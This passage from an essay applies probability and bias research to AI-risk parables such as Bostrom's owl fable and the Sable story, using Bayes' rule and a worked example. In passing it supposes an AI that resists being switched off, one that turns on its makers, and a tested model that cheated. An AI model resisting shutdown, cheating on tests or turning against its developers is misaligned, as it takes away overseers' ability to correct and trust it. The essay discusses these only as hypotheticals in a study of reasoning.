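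In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways something could happen tends to raise its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives tends to lower it. For example, people who read about a criminal trial thought it more likely to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", although both phrases describe the same outcomes. The longer wording may have reminded them that juries can fail to agree.

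Listing examples can also make an event seem less likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that typical examples made no difference to people's estimates and atypical ones lowered them. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". They may have thought mainly about the three listed diseases and forgotten more common ones.

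The mix of examples also affects how likely people think an event is. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people that compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. A more varied list replaces Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. Changes of this kind raised estimates overall, even though both lists cover every city in Europe.

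These results make it hard to guess whether a parable will make a reader more or less convinced of the risk. The mosquito-sized robots at the end of the chess story might make human extinction easier to imagine, and so more believable. They might also distract the reader from more ordinary ways AI could cause a disaster, and leave the impression that the whole idea depends on tiny robots. Someone who has read only about owls, lion cubs and baby chimpanzees may likewise think of AI risk only as the danger of a pet that grows up.

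### Long chains and many routes

Suppose that seven things have to happen for a story to come true, and that each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Each step seems likely as you read it, so it's easy to overlook how far the probability has fallen by the end. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the chance of the whole story would be about 48%.

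Suppose a disaster could happen in twenty ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 1% chance. The total is 20%, nearly the same as for the seven-step story. But someone who hears the ways one at a time can truthfully call each very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over those that can happen in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, which succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways.

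An improbable plot therefore doesn't refute the general claim it illustrates. The Sable story, including its pandemic, is very unlikely to happen exactly as told, but so is any detailed story about the future, even a pleasant one.

An improbable step matters only if the disaster couldn't happen without it. An AI could defeat humanity without a pandemic, but not without acting against people's interests in some way. The five premises in the Changing Lanes review are supposed to be necessary in this way, so multiplying their probabilities is a fair way to estimate how likely the book's conclusion is. Multiplying the probabilities of every event in the Sable story would only estimate the chance of that story happening as told.

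Defenders of a parable can misuse this reasoning too, because inventing routes to disaster is easy. If each of the twenty routes has a chance of 1 in 10,000, they add up to only 0.2%. All twenty may also depend on one premise, such as that someone will build an AI that resists being switched off. If that premise has a one in four chance of being true, the total could still be 20%. But good evidence against it would make all twenty routes less likely, so a critic would do better to look for that evidence than to argue about details such as the robots.

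### What a story is evidence of

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change your mind:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds you gave a claim before you saw the evidence, and the posterior odds are the ones you should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

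The events in a parable didn't happen, so the only evidence it provides is that somebody wrote it. Bostrom was about as likely to write a good fable about an owl whether or not very capable AI really is hard to control, because he only needed to know that owls eat small birds and that committees put off difficult jobs. Both are true however AI turns out, so the fable gives a reader almost no evidence about how hard AI is to control.

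The existence of a fable about a danger might be weak evidence that the danger is real, because people who study a danger may be more inclined to write about it if it is real. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody would write such a fable if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a reader who started at 10% should move to odds of 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. Independent evidence with a ratio of 3 would move the same reader to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%.

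| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 55% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% |

A small mistake in weighing one story becomes serious when it is repeated over many. A reader who applied a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to each of a dozen fables would go from 10% to about 50%, which would be right only if each fable were new evidence. The ratio is slightly above 1 because a fable shows that a thoughtful person is worried, and the reader learned that from the first one. Once you know that Yudkowsky is worried about AI and likes writing parables, you would expect another parable from him whether or not he's right.

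The ratio can be much higher for a report of something that happened, because an honest tester wouldn't report that a model had cheated if it hadn't. The number of cases the writer had to choose from still matters, because someone who searches thousands of transcripts will probably find something alarming.

A parable can give readers good reason to change their minds by showing them a gap in their own reasoning. Someone who assumed that any clever machine would be kind might read about the Pebblesorters and notice that they had no argument for that assumption. They should then raise their estimate of the danger, perhaps by a lot. A defender of parables could therefore fairly object to applying a ratio of 1 to everything in a parable. But the gap would matter just as much if somebody had pointed it out in a sentence. The ratio near 1 applies to whatever change is left after the reader has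 accounted for such discoveries.

### Working through the owl story

Suppose Maya is about to read Bostrom's fable for the first time. Before she starts, she writes down a claim: if developers build an AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it, people will lose control of it. She puts the chance at 10%. Films may already have influenced this figure, but writing it down lets her see how much the fable changes it.

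After reading, she restates the fable's premises as claims about AI. The fable depends on the owl being strong, wild and impossible to get rid of. She finds it easy to believe that a very capable system could do great harm and be hard to switch off. She is less sure about the third claim, that the good behaviour of weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave.

Her next job is to write an equally good story with the opposite moral. In her version, the elder wants to fetch an owlet while it's still small enough to push out of the nest, but Scronkfinkle insists on having a theory first. He spends three springs drawing talons in the mud and proving results about an idealized owl that never gets hungry. Then an owlet falls out of a tree. Within a week, a fledgling who has never heard of the theory notices that the owlet bites only when someone wakes it in daylight. By midsummer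 the flock knows how to live with an owl, and the cat has left the garden.

Maya's fable is no better as evidence than Bostrom's. Hers works only if she assumes that a gentle owlet grows into a gentle owl, while Bostrom's moral is most secure if it doesn't. Neither assumption comes from studying machines, but comparing the fables shows her that the question to look into is whether a machine that starts out gentle stays gentle.

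She might have learned something from failing to write a convincing opposite story, but only on a subject she knew well. It would be hard to write a believable story in which Mr. Humman beats an International Master through sheer confidence, because readers know roughly how chess works. Few readers know enough about training AI systems to reject either owl story as unbelievable.

Now suppose she looks for evidence about the disputed premise, which she gives a 20% chance. She thinks people would have an even chance of losing control if it is true and would keep control if it is false, which is how she arrived at 10% for the whole claim. She then finds an experiment whose result is three times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false. Her odds on the premise rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, and her estimate for the whole claim rises to about 21%. Equally strong evidence for the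 whole claim would have raised that estimate to 25%, but losing control also depends on things the experiment didn't test.

Two weeks later, Maya makes a fresh estimate without looking at her notes. If she writes 40%, the evidence she found accounts for only about half of it. She should either find a reason for the rest or lower her estimate. She should also note where each reason came from, because a story's effect on beliefs can grow over time and waiting may not remove it.

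### Whether considering the opposite works

Maya's opposite fable is a version of a technique psychologists call considering the opposite. Lord, Preston and Lepper tested it in two experiments in *Considering the opposite* (1984), one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue when they already have a view, and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It worked both when the experimenters gave explicit instructions and when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which is roughly what a rival story does.

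The technique can also help experts estimate numbers. People's estimates tend to drift towards any figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by such a figure after they had listed arguments against it. The technique is useful for anyone reading a parable in a book that also gives the author's estimate of the risk.

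*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a more recent test, had disappointing results. It compared three techniques in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before anyone knows the results. It found little evidence that considering the opposite made people less inclined to choose information favouring their own side. None of the three techniques significantly reduced people's tendency to judge evidence by whether it supported their existing views, which is one of the biases that Lord and colleagues had reduced.

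Broader training has done better. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues gave a 40-minute session to more than half of the analysts who assess national risks for one European government, and to 118 master's students. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, fell in both groups but didn't disappear. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The session combined considering the opposite with explanations of several biases and a group exercise, so the experiment didn't test that technique alone.

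These studies give Maya some reason to write the opposite story, but not to rely on it. The exercise seems most likely to help a newcomer who has no side to defend. Someone who has argued about AI risk for years may well write a weak opposite story and come away more confident.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked analysts and students how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, and their answers had no detectable relation to how biased they actually were. A reader who feels sure a fable had no effect on them therefore still has good reason to write down the number beforehand.

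### Discounting too much

Readers who know about these errors can overcorrect and reject a claim *because* it came in a story. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, reads the owl fable, finds it manipulative and drops to 2%. Ignoring the fable would have left the estimate at 10%. Bayes' rule would justify the drop only if the fable were more than five times as likely to exist if the danger isn't real, and it's hard to see why it would be.

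The best case for believing a claim less because it comes with a vivid story is that an author with solid evidence would have presented it, so an author who tells a story probably has none. This can be reasonable when the author offers only the story. But Bostrom's fable opens a long book of arguments, and Yudkowsky and Soares support theirs with a large online supplement. A reader can check those arguments instead of guessing from the style.

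Researchers have also worried that training people to resist bias would make them overcorrect. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 290 graduate students decided whether a racing team should go ahead with a race, in a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some worked on the case before a training session and some after. Those already trained were 19% less likely to choose to race, the worse answer. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports that they also came up with fewer arguments for racing, and presents the result as an answer to the worry about overcorrection.

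This is only a partial answer. The tempting option was wrong in this case, so a student who had merely learned to distrust first impressions would also have done well. A better test would include cases in which the tempting answer is correct, as it may be in some AI risk parables.

The opposite mistake, underrating dangers that have no vivid story, is harder to notice. If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, people will underestimate the likelihood of events nobody has imagined, as they did with the hung jury. Bostrom's good-story bias adds to the problem, because dull dangers rarely become stories. For example, companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could take the decisions back. The lack of a villain or decisive moment doesn't make this outcome unlikely.

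Listing the dull possibilities helps, but it can inflate the total. According to *Support Theory*, people's estimates for a claim and its opposite usually add up to about 100%, but their estimates for the separate parts of a claim tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. So Maya could first estimate the chance that people lose control of AI at all, then divide that estimate among the ways it could happen.

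Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She then gives 6% to a system that turns on its makers, like a grown owl turning on the sparrows that raised it, 5% to a gradual handover, 4% to an accident and 5% to anything she hasn't thought of. These add up to 20%, twice her first estimate. Picturing each possibility may have made it seem too likely, or her original 10% may have left some of them out. She has to go back to the evidence for each one to find out which.
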